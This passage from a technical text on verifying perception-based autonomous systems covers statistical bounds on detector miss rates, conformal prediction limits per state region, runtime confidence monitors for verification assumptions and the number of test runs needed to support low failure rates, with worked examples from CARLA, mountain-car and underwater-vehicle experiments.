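A detector with a miss rate of 1 per cent has only about a 5 per cent chance of missing nothing in 300 independent frames. After 300 such frames without a miss in one bin, an engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate there is at most about 1 per cent. If 20 bins share the 5 per cent error, each gets 0.25 per cent, and the limit rises to about 2 per cent. (The two-sided interval of Cleaveland and colleagues gives 2.2 per cent, since it reserves half of the error for the other end.)

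The number of frames needed in each bin grows only with the logarithm of the number of bins, but establishing a low miss rate takes many more frames. With 20 bins, 300 frames per bin without a miss, or 6,000 in total, put an upper limit of 2 per cent on the miss rate. If a requirement needs a detection in each of 30 successive frames, that limit guarantees a probability of only 0.98³⁰ = 0.55 of meeting it. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 6,000 frames per bin without a miss, or 120,000 in total.

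These frames must be independent, and frames from the same approach usually aren't. The CARLA data contain about ten frames per second, so a car at 6 metres per second produces eight or nine nearly identical images in each 5-metre bin. Over 500 approaches, this gives about 4,300 frames per bin. If the detector usually gives the same answer for every frame in a bin during one approach, those frames provide closer to 500 frames' worth of independent evidence, and the correct interval is almost three times as wide as the calculated one. Using one frame per bin from each approach would avoid the problem.

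### Conformal prediction for whole runs

Conformal prediction avoids the question of independence between frames by treating a whole run as one observation. It starts from a list of N past errors, sorted by size, and gives a limit for the next one:

$$P\bigl(z_{\text{new}} \le z_{(k)}\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest past error, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, k is 95. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest past error.

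The argument requires all the errors, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Successive frames are not exchangeable, because errors carry over from one frame to the next and change as the vehicle moves. Separate runs are exchangeable if they use the same controller and their starting points and noise come from the same distribution.

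In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) divide the states into M regions and record the largest perception error in each region during each run. Perception is much worse in some regions than in others, so a single limit for all of them would be too loose. They set a separate limit for each region, which a new run exceeds with probability at most α/M. The tool Verisig then calculates every state the system can reach if all errors stay within their limits. With probability at least 1 − α, a new run stays within these states at every step, however its errors depend on one another.

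Using regions also requires less data. The formula gives a finite limit only if N + 1 is at least 1 divided by the allowed error. With an overall error of 5 per cent, separate limits for 90 time steps would require at least 1,799 runs, while limits for seven regions require at least 139.

Waite and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image. They simulated 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. With a single error limit, the largest reachable set was 0.939 wide, more than half the length of the 1.8-unit track. Using seven regions reduced the width to 0.115, while an earlier method whose limits vary over time gave 0.225.

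In a longer follow-up, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, let the allowed error differ between regions and added a small racing car that uses laser scans. They also gave the time-based method more data for tuning, which reduced its figure for the mountain car to 0.177. The advantage of regions is therefore real but smaller than it first seemed, and their verification took 256 hours instead of 48. The share of test runs within the error limits was close to the target of 95 per cent:

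| System | Limits by region | Limits by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 94.7–96.1% | 94.2–95.3% |
| Racing car | 96.6–97.7% | 94.6–95.6% |

A detector with only yes-or-no output has no error size of this kind. An engineer could instead record the most consecutive misses in each run. If the conformal limit on that number is seven frames, a checker could determine whether the car stops safely under every pattern of misses with no more than seven in a row.

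### What the 95 per cent is an average over

Like calibration, the conformal guarantee is an average, so it can be too optimistic for some runs. If 99 per cent of day runs stay within the limits but only 79 per cent of night runs do, the overall figure is still 95 per cent when 80 per cent of runs are by day.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration datasets. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires only exchangeability for this average guarantee, but assumes independent data from a single distribution for a guarantee about the particular dataset an engineer has collected. The difference matters for small datasets. With 99 calibration runs and a 95 per cent target, about one dataset in 40 produces a limit that fewer than 90 per cent of new runs stay within. With the 1,500 runs that Waite and colleagues used for their limits,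 the true share typically differs from 95 per cent by about half a percentage point, which helps explain why a few of the measured shares fall slightly below the target.

Changing the controller can break the guarantee even if the road and the camera stay the same. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a larger safety margin leads to different control decisions, and so to different future errors. A new environment can also break the guarantee. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the usual guarantees "collapse" after a distribution shift. They plan with a generative model of the environment and use robust conformal prediction to allow for differences between that model and the real data, but only up to an assumed size.

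Waite and colleagues trained their mountain-car network on sharp images, then applied the same blur to the images in the calibration and test runs. They call this out-of-distribution noise because the network was not trained on blurred images. The results show that the limits can hold on images unlike the training data if the calibration data include such images, but they do not show that the limits would hold for a kind of blur missing from the calibration runs.

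Intervals from counts have the same weakness. Collecting more frames in clear weather narrows the interval without bringing it any closer to the detection probability in fog. The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Point estimates | Widened intervals | Conformal limits for runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow for limited data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allow for variation within a bin or region | No | If the widening is large enough | Yes |
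| Allow for dependence between frames | No | Only within the limits | Yes |
| Allow for new conditions | No | No | No |

### Monitors that use confidence during operation

An engineer cannot list every condition in advance, but a system can check during operation whether the assumptions behind its verification still seem to hold. Confidence suits this check because the system needs a probability given its observations.

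Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, verify a system under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they build a monitor that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the assumption holds, and they recalibrate this confidence with Platt scaling. They then combine the recalibrated confidences into a single confidence that the verified guarantee holds. Their monitors use particle filters and consistency tests instead of a detector's softmax, but the method treats each monitor as a black box, so a recalibrated detector score could serve as a monitor's output.

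If safety depends on two assumptions, the simplest combination is the product of their confidences, which is exact for independent assumptions and perfectly calibrated monitors. If violations tend to occur together, the product is too low, which is the safe direction. If they tend to occur separately, it is too high. Ruchkin and colleagues also derive a limit on the product's expected calibration error. With M₁ and M₂ for the two confidences, and e₁ and e₂ for their largest calibration errors at any value, the limit is

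$$\max\Bigl[\,4e_1e_2,\;\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\Bigr]$$

The limit on the product's error holds only under several conditions, including that the two assumptions are independent given the combined confidence. It is useful only for very good monitors. In a mountain-car test, the two monitors' largest measured errors were 16 and 32 percentage points, which puts the limit above 50 points, although the product's measured error was 9 points.

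Two experiments compared the combined confidence with actual safety. In one, the mountain car had to reach the top within 110 steps, on a hill that was sometimes steeper than the verification assumed. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay within a certain distance of a pipeline, and one of its fins sometimes jammed. The table gives the expected calibration error as a prediction of safety, in percentage points:

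| Confidence used | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 28.5 | 11.1 |
| Second monitor alone | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| Product | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Weighted average | 22.3 | 18.8 |
| Logistic regression on both | 12.9 | 7.9 |

The product was better than either monitor alone. The logistic regression did at least as well, but it needs data in which both monitors ran at the same time. The product doesn't need such data, so separate teams can develop the monitors. Some of the remaining error arises because a system can stay safe after an assumption fails. When an assumption failed, the mountain car stayed safe in 18 per cent of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6 per cent.

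Overconfidence is worse for safety than underconfidence, so Ruchkin and colleagues also recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product had overstated safety by up to 18 points. After recalibration, it understated safety at every level, but its average error rose from 11 to 31 points. For the mountain car, the largest overstatement stayed at 18 points because the highest confidences became less cautious.

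Errors of 10 points would make a transition probability unusable in a model that multiplies it over hundreds of steps. They matter less in a monitor that warns an operator or switches to a backup controller. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor for early warning rather than as a final verdict.

### Testing the final probability

An engineer can compare a model's satisfaction probability with new runs, whatever numbers went into the model. The engineer must finalize the predictions before the runs start and must not use those runs to fit a recalibration map, a threshold or an interval. The engineer then groups cases with similar predictions and calculates the share of each group that met the requirement, with a Clopper-Pearson interval for that share.

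In the earlier video search example, 180 of the 200 videos with a satisfaction probability of 0.99 satisfied the rule. The 95 per cent interval for the true share is 0.85 to 0.94, which rules out 0.99. If a model gives only a lower bound, the test refutes the model when the whole interval lies below that bound. In the CARLA experiment, the 500 braking runs would refute any model whose lower bound on the safety probability was above 0.38.

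Low failure rates take many more runs to demonstrate. If a system fails once in 1,000 runs on average, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at about 3,000 runs. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 if one run fails. Supporting a rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million runs without a failure.

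A system also must be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would get through 3,000 runs without failure only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so 74 per cent of the time.

A model can reduce the number of full runs needed, because the same perception data can be used to answer many questions. The 181,000 CARLA frames can be used in models with other starting distances, speeds and controllers, as long as the detection probability depends only on the distance. The 500 braking runs tested only one controller from one starting distance and speed.
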